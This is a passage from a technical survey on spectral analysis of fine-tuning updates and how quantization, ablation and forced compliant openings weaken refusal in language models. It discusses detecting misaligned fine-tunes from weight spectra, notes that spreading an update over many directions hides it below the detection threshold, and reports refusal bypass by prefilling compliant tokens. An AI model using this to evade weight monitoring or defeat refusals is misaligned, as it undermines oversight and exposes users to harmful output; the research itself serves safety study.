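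Xie and Alanwar wanted to explain "intruder dimensions", which Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) had described in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. These are leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights that resemble none of the pretrained ones, and they appear with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar scaled 18 LoRA adapters up and down and recorded the strength at which the first intruder appeared in each matrix. The predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of 9,840 cases. This is a loose test, since assigning every matrix the median measured threshold of its adapter does equally well. But that median requires the measurements in advance and can't be used to predict which matrices develop intruders first. The computed thresholds also ranked the matrices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66.

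Real intruders typically appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. The formula assumes that the update is randomly positioned relative to the pretrained singular vectors, but trained updates are not. Xie and Alanwar showed the effect of position by building artificial updates of equal norm. A concentrated update in a random position produced an intruder in every matrix, at the predicted strength, while one aligned with the leading pretrained directions never produced any.

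In a Mistral 7B adapter, strengthening the update only in layers predicted to be above this threshold raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.9 to 9,340. A change of the same total norm in the other layers raised it to 39. In Qwen and Llama, the difference was only about 1.5-fold. These tests measured general language ability, so they don't show whether refusal fails at the same point.

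By contrast, full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B spread the update's energy over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. PCA on the fine-tuned weights alone would not find such an update, but the model still used it.

### The concentrated part of a later update

Anyone with the weights from before and after a later fine-tune can subtract them to isolate ΔW′. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) report that the top singular vectors of such a difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours. By monitoring activations along these directions, they detected when a model was processing a topic it had been trained to forget, with up to 95% accuracy.

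Gupta (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, a manuscript from June 2026, turns this idea into an explicit spiked matrix model. The goal is to detect a fine-tune that has given a model a harmful objective, without needing any examples of bad behaviour. For a weight matrix with p rows and q columns, where q is at most p, the model is

ΔW′ = N + β₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + βᵣaᵣbᵣᵀ

The vectors aᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the bᵢ. N is the diffuse part of the update. Gupta makes two assumptions:

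- The entries of N are independent random numbers with mean zero and the same variance σ², and N is independent of the signal directions.
- A misaligned fine-tune puts its signal into a few directions, while a benign one with the same energy spreads it over many. The energy of a matrix is its squared norm.

The strength of each signal direction relative to the noise is

tᵢ = βᵢ²/(pσ²)

Gupta uses θ for this quantity, t, which is the square of the θ in the earlier formulas. A direction is therefore visible only if its t exceeds √γ, where γ = q/p.

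The main result follows in a few lines. The energy of the signal is the sum of the βᵢ², which equals pσ²τ, where τ is the sum of the tᵢ. Fixing the energy fixes τ. If the signal spreads evenly over r directions, each of them has strength τ/r, and they are visible only if

τ/r > √γ, or equivalently r < τ/√γ

The critical rank is τ/√γ. When an update's energy is spread evenly over at least that many directions, every direction falls to the threshold or below and the signal disappears into the bulk, even though its total energy is unchanged. An even spread is the hardest case to detect, because the largest of r numbers is never smaller than their average. A high-rank update remains visible if it puts enough of its energy into one direction.

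For example, in a square matrix of width 4,096 with τ = 16, the signal has 0.4% as much energy as the noise, and the critical rank is 16. If all of the signal lies in one direction, then t = 16 and PCA recovers it with an overlap of 0.94. If the signal is spread evenly over 20 directions, then t = 0.8 in each and PCA recovers none of them. In a feed-forward matrix of 11,008 by 4,096, the critical rank for the same τ is 26.

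The threshold applies to signals whose rank stays small compared with the size of the matrix. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (2025) analyses signals whose rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. Such signals change the shape of the bulk, and the critical strength depends on the rank as well as the shape of the matrix. An update spread over hundreds or thousands of directions may require this theory instead.

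Gupta does not test the second assumption, on which the whole method depends, and says so. Earlier research showed that a rank-one adapter is enough to cause broad misalignment, but this does not establish that misaligned fine-tunes usually have low rank, or anything about the rank of benign ones. Gupta proposes to fine-tune the same base model once for a harmful objective and once for a neutral one, rescale the two updates to equal energy and compare their ranks. Both must be full fine-tunes, because a LoRA adapter's rank is fixed in advance and the adapter has no bulk from which a spike could emerge.

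A visible spike would also need further checks before anyone could link it to a behaviour. Gupta cites a case of misalignment in which the adapter's direction had a cosine of only about 0.04 with the activation direction that controlled the behaviour. Ablating that activation direction removed most of the misalignment. The leading direction of a weight update may therefore differ from the direction that an activation study would find, and the same may be true of refusal.

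### Comparing real updates with random matrices

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured how far real updates depart from pure noise. Altaf fully fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instructions, Python code, Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled. For each model, all runs used about the same number of tokens.

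Altaf also trained the Qwen model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. In a control run, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives averages over all of Qwen's attention and feed-forward matrices, with the first two measures as a share of the maximum possible rank.

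| Matrix | Singular values at least 1% of the largest | Stable rank | Energy in the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Update from code | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Update from shuffled words | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Update from DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Update from half-swapped DPO | 96.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
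| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

A real update looks almost like noise when we count its singular values, but very different from noise when we measure its stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the energy in the top direction. Both results are correct because an update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that still holds most of the energy. A single spike does not fully explain the difference from noise. When the top direction is removed from both, the instruction update has a stable rank of 12.6%, compared with 44.0% for noise. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern of strong directions and a weak tail in 12 settings that covered different models and two methods of preference training.

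Altaf then examined thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. They included ordinary chat models and their base versions, successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and models specialised in code or mathematics. In every pair, the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. On average, each matrix had between 22 and 243 singular values above the largest expected from a random matrix of the same norm.

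These results are a problem for Gupta's second assumption. If ordinary fine-tuning produces dozens of spikes, finding one is not evidence of misalignment. Gupta's method would probably find even more spikes, because it estimates the noise level from the bulk alone, which gives a lower edge. The shape of an update also doesn't show whether the training was related to alignment. On Qwen, training on instructions, Wikipedia and code gave nearly the same stable rank, and the most concentrated update came from shuffled text, which Altaf could not explain.

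The DPO runs come closest to a comparison at equal energy, since the real and control updates had the same norm. On new pairs, the model trained on real preferences chose the better reply 65% of the time and the control 51%, but the singular values of their updates looked almost the same. The updates from two real DPO runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.084, compared with 0.001 between the second run and the control. So training on real preferences may affect an update's direction even if its singular values look the same. Altaf did not train a misaligned model, so such models may still have more concentrated updates than benign ones.

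The study also found that rounding the stored weights can erase an update. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. In Altaf's first round of experiments, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, 77% to 98% of them never changed because most steps were too small to reach the next available value. The final experiments used 32 bits. In the released OLMo 2 models, the DPO stage left 39% of the stored weights unchanged, and the reinforcement learning stage that followed left 52% unchanged. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than anything bf16 rounding alone could produce. Much of the apparent diffuse bulk in such an update may therefore be rounding error.

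### A worked threshold for a weight update

We can use these measurements to estimate roughly how large an update must be for its top direction to stand out from rounding error. The arithmetic below is illustrative and assumes that the rounding error is independent random noise.

Take a square matrix W of width d. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured a 4-bit rounding error with 0.107 times the norm of the weights, so each entry of E has a standard deviation of about 0.107‖W‖/d, where ‖W‖ is the norm of W. For a square matrix, the BBP threshold is √d times this standard deviation:

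threshold = 0.107‖W‖/√d

If the top direction has 4.2% of the update's energy, its singular value is √0.042, or 0.205, times ‖ΔW‖. It exceeds the threshold if

‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ > 0.107/(0.205√d) ≈ 0.52/√d

This threshold is 0.8% of the size of the weights for d = 4,096 and 1.7% for d = 896, the width of Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the pretrained weights are the noise instead, 1 replaces 0.107, and the threshold rises to about 7.6% at d = 4,096. The true threshold is probably higher, because pretrained matrices have a few large singular values. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest singular value of a typical square query matrix is about twice that of a random matrix with the same norm.

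The 4.2% is an average over matrices of different shapes in one small model. The top direction holds less in that model's square matrices. It holds about 3.5% in the query matrices, where the threshold is 1.9% instead of 1.7%, and about 2.0% in the attention output matrices, where the threshold is 2.6%.

Using 4.2% for a matrix of width 4,096 is a bigger leap. Altaf's figures for larger models suggest that the stable rank grows with the width, so that the top direction holds a smaller share. If the stable rank is a fraction f of the width, that share is 1/(fd), and the width cancels out of the condition:

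‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ > 0.107√f

For Qwen3-8B, f averages 0.082 and the threshold is 3.1%, almost four times the first estimate. The table shows the results of this formula for several of the released pairs.

| Update | Size relative to the weights | Threshold with 4-bit rounding as noise | Threshold with the earlier weights as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to chat model | 8.4% | 3.1% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to instruction-tuned | 9.8% | 3.0% | 28% |
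| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to chat model | 1.2% | 2.4% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 1B, instruction-tuned to DPO | 0.4% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base to mathematics model | 156% | 4.8% | 45% |

By this estimate, the top direction would remain recoverable after 4-bit rounding in some chat updates but not in others. The numbers are accurate only to within a factor of a few, because the estimate uses an average over all matrix shapes for square matrices and takes the rounding error from a single model. They are even less certain for the OLMo 2 DPO update, much of which may already be rounding error from bf16.

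Refusal may also lie along a weaker direction than the top one. If that direction held 0.1% of the update's energy at d = 4,096, the update would have to be at least 5.3% of the size of the weights for PCA to find the direction under 4-bit rounding. Someone who already knew the direction on one side of the matrix could still detect it in a smaller update.

### Matrices for which the threshold hardly matters

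In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) objects that the BBP threshold can be "vacuous" because every observed mode lies far above it. Xu studied how small transformers change during training, using a matrix in which each row contains the change in all of the model's parameters at one training step. Ten consecutive steps give a matrix with 10 rows and about 160 million columns. In two models, even the smallest singular value was 8 to 63 times the threshold. Xu therefore looked for gaps between the singular values and found that the largest gap usually came after the first or second.

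The threshold for a matrix of this shape is very low. With γ at about 6 × 10⁻⁸, γ^(1/4) is 0.016, so a direction that recurs from step to step needs to be only about 1.6% as strong as the noise to be detectable. But the ratios Xu reports do not show that every mode is signal. The threshold applies to the strength of a spike before the noise is added, and Xu compared it with singular values that include the noise. In a pure noise matrix of this shape, all ten singular values would be about 64 times the threshold, as high as any ratio Xu reports.

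The objection does not carry over to a single weight matrix. In a square matrix, a spike starts to separate from the noise once it is more than half as strong as the noise's largest singular value. Xu also expects the threshold to matter again for small individual layers, for windows of many more steps and for very noisy training. When the pretrained weights are the noise, the threshold can be irrelevant for the opposite reason. The full fine-tunes of Xie and Alanwar, for example, stayed more than a hundred times below it. When 4-bit rounding is the noise, the chat and preference updates in Altaf's collection are within roughly a factor of four of the threshold, some above and some below.

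## How a weakened direction changes the model's answer

Later layers read fixed directions in the residual stream, so they can respond to a refusal signal that PCA would not find in the weights. How much of the signal reaches those layers and whether it is enough to produce a refusal are separate calculations.

### How much of the signal gets through

The following derivation uses a simplified model with one square matrix, one signal direction, and noise entries that are independent of each other and of the input. Real transformers also contain attention and nonlinear functions, so the results are only rough estimates.

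Let the matrix have width d and take the form

W = s·uvᵀ + E

where u and v have length one, s is the strength of the signal, and the entries of E have mean zero and standard deviation σ. For an input x, a later layer that reads the direction u receives

uᵀWx = s(v·x) + uᵀEx

The first term is the signal. The second is a weighted sum of all d² noise entries, where the entry in row i and column j has weight uᵢxⱼ. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is |x|² because u has length one, so the noise in the later layer's reading has a standard deviation of σ|x|, whatever the width of the matrix.

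If x points along v, the signal is s|x|, which exceeds the noise once s is greater than σ. PCA can recover the direction only if s is greater than σ√d, which is 64σ at d = 4,096. At s = 10σ, PCA can't recover the direction, even though the later layer receives a signal ten times as strong as the noise.

The gap arises because E turns x into a random vector of length σ√d|x|, spread over all d directions, with only σ|x| of it along u. A layer that reads u is affected only by the noise along u, while an observer who doesn't know u has to deal with the noise in all d directions.

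The advantage over PCA is smaller when x is poorly aligned with v. If the cosine between them is c, the signal s must exceed σ/c. At a cosine of 0.1, s must exceed 10σ, and at 1/64 the advantage disappears.

Varshney gives a relative error of 0.107 for 4-bit rounding. Kaya measured similar errors in two chat models, where the median error per matrix ranged from 0.093 to 0.118 across three quantizers. With errors this size, a typical component of a matrix's output is about nine times as large as the noise in it. The refusal signal would be too small to distinguish from the noise only if it were about a tenth the size of a typical component, or smaller.

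*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) proved a general version of this for activations. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, a subspace's signal-to-noise ratio is the whole activation's ratio multiplied by α, the subspace's energy per dimension divided by the average across all dimensions. Refusal is therefore fragile when its subspace has little energy per dimension, regardless of how many dimensions it has. At a relative error of 0.107, a subspace with α = 0.01 would contain slightly more noise than signal.

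Xu and colleagues suggest that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01, which would explain why some of their models lost refusals while perplexity hardly changed. The preview post by Arditi and colleagues points the other way, since prompts varied most along the direction that separated harmful from harmless ones, so that direction probably has more energy than average. Both findings may be right, because Xu and colleagues compressed different numbers, namely the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

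### Noise from many layers

A model with 32 layers has about 64 matrices that write to the residual stream, one in each attention block and one in each feed-forward block. If each adds independent noise of size σ|x| along u, the total noise is √64 = 8 times as large. A signal written by a single matrix must therefore exceed 8σ, which is an eighth of what PCA needs. If many layers write the refusal signal, the signal grows in proportion to the number of layers while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so each layer can contribute less.

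Later layers may also amplify the errors they receive. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, studied 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The magnitude of the residual stream in the original model helped predict which texts would have large errors after quantization, and they hypothesised that this magnitude affects how errors grow and accumulate across layers. Different methods tended to fail on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. The amount of noise therefore depends on the prompt in ways that the simplified model leaves out.

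Noise also weakens the signal indirectly, through the normalisation layers that rescale activations to a standard length before the next block. If a matrix adds random noise of relative size ε, it lengthens the output by a factor of √(1 + ε²). Rescaling then divides the whole output, including the signal, by that factor. After k matrices in a row, the remaining share of the signal is (1 + ε²)^(−k/2).

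| Relative error ε | Signal lost per matrix | Signal left after 32 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.107 | 0.6% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 3% |

The signal declines smoothly as the error grows, with no critical error at which it suddenly vanishes. Real models probably lose less of the signal at a given error, because each block's output is only one part of the residual stream and the rest bypasses the block.

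A weakened refusal direction can change the model's answer if the compliance score doesn't shrink along with the refusal score. In the earlier toy model, where the refusal score was 10 and the compliance score 6, losing 17% of the refusal score reduces the decision margin from 4 to 2.3, and losing more than 40% makes the model comply.

### An error that all prompts share

So far E has been random, but a quantized model has one particular E, which stays the same for every prompt. To see what this implies, write the activation as x = μ + δ, where μ is the mean over a set of prompts and δ is how one prompt differs from it. The noise that the later layer receives is then

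uᵀEx = uᵀEμ + uᵀEδ

The term uᵀEμ is the same for every prompt in the set. Its typical size is σ|μ|, while the part that varies between prompts has typical size σ|δ|. Activations on similar prompts often point in similar directions. If two of them typically have a cosine of 0.9, μ accounts for 90% of the squared length, and the shared term is typically three times as large as the varying one. Quantization would therefore shift all the refusal scores by nearly the same amount.

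Multiplying E by a number a should therefore multiply the offset by a, so half the error produces half the offset, and −E produces the opposite offset. Over many random draws of E the offset should average zero, although a single draw typically produces an offset of size σ|μ|. Kaya found this pattern in the behaviour of two chat models by reversing and scaling their real rounding errors and comparing them with random ones.

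Attenuation, unlike the offset, depends on ε², so reversing the sign of the error leaves it unchanged and doubling a small error roughly quadruples it. Small errors should therefore act mainly through the offset, with attenuation mattering more as they grow.

The offset also depends on the prompts through their mean activation μ. Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless questions have different means, so the same E could raise the refusal score on one set and lower it on another.

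### From a score to a decision

Suppose that a perturbation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation η to the decision margin m. The probability that a refusal flips to compliance is then

P(flip) = Φ(−m/η)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A refusal with a margin of almost zero flips half the time. At one noise unit (m = η) the probability is 16%, at two units 2.3%, and at three 0.1%. Xu and colleagues derived the same formula by treating refusal as a linear classifier.

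The share of refusals that flip is the average of this probability over all refused prompts. When the noise is small, this share is approximately 0.4ρη, where ρ is the density of margins just above zero, so it grows in proportion to the noise, without a threshold. If 5% of refusals have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise with η = 0.5 flips about 1% of all refusals, and noise with η = 1 flips about 2%.

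The decline is steeper when prompts have similar margins, but independent noise never produces a sudden jump. Xu and colleagues calculated that a refusal has less than a 5% chance of flipping if the noise is below about 0.6 times its margin, and more than a 25% chance if the noise is above about 1.5 times its margin. Even if every prompt had the same margin, the noise would have to grow 2.5-fold to raise the chance of flipping from 5% to 25%.

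An offset shared by all prompts has a different effect. The table lists refusal rates for two hypothetical models whose margins on harmful prompts are normally distributed with mean 4. One model has bunched margins, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other has spread margins, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

| Change to the margins | Bunched margins | Spread margins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
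| Independent noise, η = 2 | 97% | 89% |
| Independent noise, η = 4 | 84% | 80% |
| Independent noise, η = 8 | 69% | 68% |
| Shared offset of −3 | 98% | 66% |
| Shared offset of −4 | 50% | 50% |
| Shared offset of −5 | 2% | 34% |

Under independent noise, both models' refusal rates decline gradually and stay above 50%. Under a shared offset, the model with bunched margins goes from refusing almost all prompts to almost none as the offset moves from −3 to −5. Refusal can collapse suddenly just because many prompts have similar margins and receive the same error, so a sudden collapse is not evidence of a BBP transition.

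### Tests on reward models and judges

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested the flip formula most thoroughly, using reward models. These models score replies rather than refusing requests, and developers train on the scores or use them to select the best reply. Here the margin is the difference between the scores of two replies, and a flip means that quantization changes which reply scores higher.

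The team tested 30 combinations of model and 4-bit quantizer on 2,985 pairs of replies. They took η to be the standard deviation of the changes in margin, measured it on half of the pairs and used it to predict the flip rate on the other half.

In every combination, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips occurred where the margin was less than two noise units. This agrees well with the formula, which predicts about 98% if the margins are evenly spread near zero. But the predicted flip rate was too high in all 30 cases, typically by 20% to 45%. For the smallest model with the NF4 quantizer, the predicted rate was 11.8% and the observed rate was 7.5%.

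Shewale and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. One possible cause is that pairs with small margins consist of more similar replies. In the simplified model, the noise in a comparison is proportional to the distance between the two replies' activations, so these pairs would have below-average noise.

Larger models were less fragile because their margins were wider relative to the noise. Under NF4, the share of comparisons with margins within two noise units fell from 24.9% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

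The results are stronger evidence that margins matter than that the Gaussian curve is correct. Any formula that predicts more flips at smaller margins identifies the same comparisons as vulnerable. Counting flips on 200 sample problems predicted the overall flip rate with an average error of 0.99 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the Gaussian formula. When the team calibrated on one dataset and predicted another, the Gaussian formula did much better than a simple count, but a logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the Gaussian formula.

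Flips in opposite directions can also cancel out. In a 1-billion-parameter model, NF4 changed 119 decisions. Of these, 60 got worse and 59 got better, so accuracy moved by only 0.03 points. A refusal rate may likewise stay constant while the model starts complying with some harmful requests and refusing others it used to answer.

Reward models are an easier case than refusal in one respect. Subtracting the scores of two replies cancels any offset they share, while refusal has no second reply to cancel the offset. These experiments therefore test the noise part of the theory but barely test the effect of a shared offset.

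Shewale and colleagues also tested three generative judges, which are chat models asked to name the better of two replies. The formula's prediction was too low in two of six cases. For Qwen2.5-3B with simple rounding, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%. Some decisions flipped even with margins of three to five noise units, where Gaussian noise should flip almost none. Since models that refuse also generate text, this failure may be more relevant to refusal than the formula's success with reward models.

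The judges' decisions also shifted systematically. On pairs with one correct solution and one persuasive but wrong one, NF4 quantization made 73 of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions worse and 35 better, while it made 61 of Mistral-7B's worse and 125 better. An offset specific to each model could explain why the same quantizer harmed one and helped the other, but zero-mean noise does not.

### Tests on language models

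Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted how often the most likely next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The margin is the gap in log-probability between the two most likely tokens. If shifts in the margin are small and equally likely in both directions, the flip rate should be half the average size of the shift times the density of margins at zero. This is the same rule as 0.4ρη, but it does not assume Gaussian noise.

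On five collections of text, the typical flip rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the prediction. Among positions with small margins, a median of 50.4% of the shifts were downward, so there was no general bias. Rounding, pruning and random Gaussian noise had effects of different sizes on the margins, but the effects were otherwise nearly the same. As rounding went from 8 bits down to about 3, the number of flips grew roughly in proportion to the shift in the model's outputs. At 2 bits, 94% to 100% of tokens changed.

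Felicio also looked for a measure that estimates the flip rate directly. The best was total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of token probabilities. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The more common KL divergence worked well for comparing copies of one model on one text, but its relation to the flip rate varied fourfold between models and texts.

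These tests used ordinary text and gave both models the same preceding tokens, so they show how often single tokens change but not how a change affects the rest of a reply.

The Gaussian curve fits well in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), a curve with one fitted scale differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in another. About half of the near ties flipped (47% and 51%), as expected if the noise has no preferred direction.

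Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) give a different account, in which quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, the fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates in 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) states the relation as

m′ ≈ c·m + b

with c usually below one. In the simplified model, c corresponds to attenuation and b to the shared offset. If b is zero, shrinkage alone can't flip a decision, because cm has the same sign as m. It only brings the margin closer to zero, where noise or an offset can flip it more easily.

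*Sirius-Tiamat* tested this relation on a small model that chooses among fixed options. Only a simpler finding, that answers flip when their margins are small, held for every compression setting. In pairs of one flipped and one unflipped item, the flipped item had the smaller original margin 72% to 99% of the time, depending on the setting. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found something similar in 50 quantized models tested for social bias. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased without any change in the overall score, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

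Some of this noise comes from the software that runs the model. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted identical 4-bit copies of two models, 20 of 2,400 decisions changed for one model and 22 for the other. Quantizing the original weights to 4 bits changed between 84 and 139 decisions.

The test closest to refusal comes from Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared how random weight noise and real 4-bit rounding errors affect the margin at the first token. According to Kaya's summary, the refusals that broke were again those with the smallest margins in the original model, but there were more flips than the noise model predicted. The noise model also underestimated the damage for some of the judges.

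### When refusal collapses

Xu and colleagues compressed the stored keys and values of chat models, left the weights unchanged, and directly measured the loss of refusals. The table shows the share of each model's original refusals that became compliance on a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
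| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 79.6% |

The paper attributes the sharpest collapses in refusal to narrow margins that lie close together, but under its formula such margins can't fully explain them. Noise with mean zero can flip at most half of the refusals, because every refusal starts with a positive margin. At 2 bits, eight of the nine main models lost more than half of their refusals.

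Gemma's collapse is also too sudden for noise alone to explain. Going from 3 to 2 bits makes the rounding step 2.3 times larger. If the noise grows by the same factor, a flip rate of 0.8% can rise to at most about 15%, even if all margins are equal, but the observed rate was 91.8%. This requires a systematic change, such as a shared offset or the loss of the refusal signal.

A shared offset towards compliance doesn't fit all the evidence either. On a different set of prompts, the 2-bit version of Yi stopped refusing 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before, but its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. A shared offset would have moved both groups in the same direction. Yi seems to have lost much of its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

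Some of the losses reflect general damage to the model. Qwen's perplexity, for example, was already 1,803 times higher at 6 bits. Mistral at 4 bits is a clearer case of selective damage, because it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. A loss of that size is compatible with the noise formula.

### The first tokens of a reply

A chat model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A reply that starts with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure, here is" tends to continue as an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) reported that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens and that forcing a compliant opening bypasses it.

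The margin at the start of the reply therefore matters most. If every token gave the model an independent 1% chance of abandoning its refusal, a refusal of 100 tokens would fail 63% of the time. When the opening largely determines whether the model refuses, noise has only a few chances to change the outcome. But an early change can affect the entire reply, because all the later tokens depend on the opening.

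Kaya measured the effect of the opening in three unquantized models by making them start their replies to 562 harmful requests with the first tokens of a compliant reply. These tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed. The table shows how often the model went on to produce harmful content, according to an automatic judge.

| Model | No forced tokens | 2 forced tokens | 8 forced tokens |
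|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6% | 10.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 29.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 3.2% | 10.5% |

In Llama, almost the entire increase comes from the first two forced tokens. In Qwen3, most of it comes between the second token and the eighth. The true rates are probably higher than the judge's, at least for Qwen2.5-3B. With eight forced tokens, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of that model's replies, averaged over the original and a 4-bit copy, while human labelers found it in 38.3%.

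Even so, most replies did not go on to provide the harmful content, so a model can still refuse after a compliant start. The margins for these later refusals may be much smaller than the margin at the first token. A perturbation too weak to change how a reply begins could therefore still weaken refusal once a user has forced a compliant opening.

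## How many directions carry refusal, and what removing them shows

The calculations so far treated refusal as one signal along one direction. If several directions carry it, noise can hide some of them while the rest still produce refusals. Researchers count these directions mainly by removing a direction (ablation) and checking whether the model still refuses.

### What an ablation can establish

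Removing a direction tests whether refusal depends on it, while adding it to harmless prompts tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal. The two results can differ, as the earlier toy model can show. That model refuses when its refusal score exceeds a compliance score of 6, and here two directions contribute to the refusal score.

| Contributions | Score without the first direction | Is the first direction needed? | Is it enough alone? |
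|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | yes | no |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | no | yes |

In the last row, someone who ablates the directions one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Directions can also act in sequence. If the model first detects harm and then decides to refuse, removing either signal stops the refusal, so the ablation does not show which one it removed. Joad and colleagues cite two studies that support such a sequence. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found evidence that harm-related directions are already present in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's message, before the model starts its reply. Zhang and Sun (2026) split refusal into one direction that detects harm and another that carries out the refusal.

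The removed component may also have other uses. In seven chat models tested in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablating the usual difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 3.0 to 8.3 points.

Most importantly for the threshold question, ablation does not measure how strong a direction is relative to noise. It subtracts the whole component, whether that component is twice or two hundred times as strong as the noise. Two models can therefore respond identically to ablation but tolerate very different amounts of rounding error.

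### Different refusals, similar effects

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, six of them based on safety or content policy. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

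Adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The test set contained 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. With steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the first group and 93% to 100% of the second, depending on the direction. The wording of the replies also varied with the direction. For example, directions from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it isn't human.

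These figures are weaker evidence for a common mechanism than they appear, because differences are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. Exceptions included the direction from incomplete requests, which at the reported strength left Qwen-7B at 50% and 47%, about where it started. But the team found broadly the same trade-off at lower strengths, and steering along randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

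Ablation separated the directions more clearly. The table shows the share of refusals that disappeared on a pool of prompts from all categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From the most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

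In tests on each category separately, removing a safety direction eliminated nearly all safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of other refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma, since more than half of the categories concern safety. In both results, though, removing one category's direction left some refusals in place.

A small calculation shows why the mixture does better. If 11 unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5 are stacked into a matrix, the largest singular value is √6, or 2.45, and belongs to their average direction. The other ten are all √0.5, or 0.71. The average direction has an overlap (squared cosine) of 0.55 with each vector, compared with 0.25 between any two vectors. Removing the average therefore removes more than twice as much of each vector's squared length as removing another category's direction does. The average is also about 3.5 times as strong as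 the other ten directions, so if independent noise were added to this matrix, the differences between categories would disappear into the bulk at a much lower noise level than the common part would.

Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern in the internal features using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active features out of many thousands. A small set of features recurred across categories, and a longer list appeared in only one or a few. Combinations of the top refusal features reproduced the category directions with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97.

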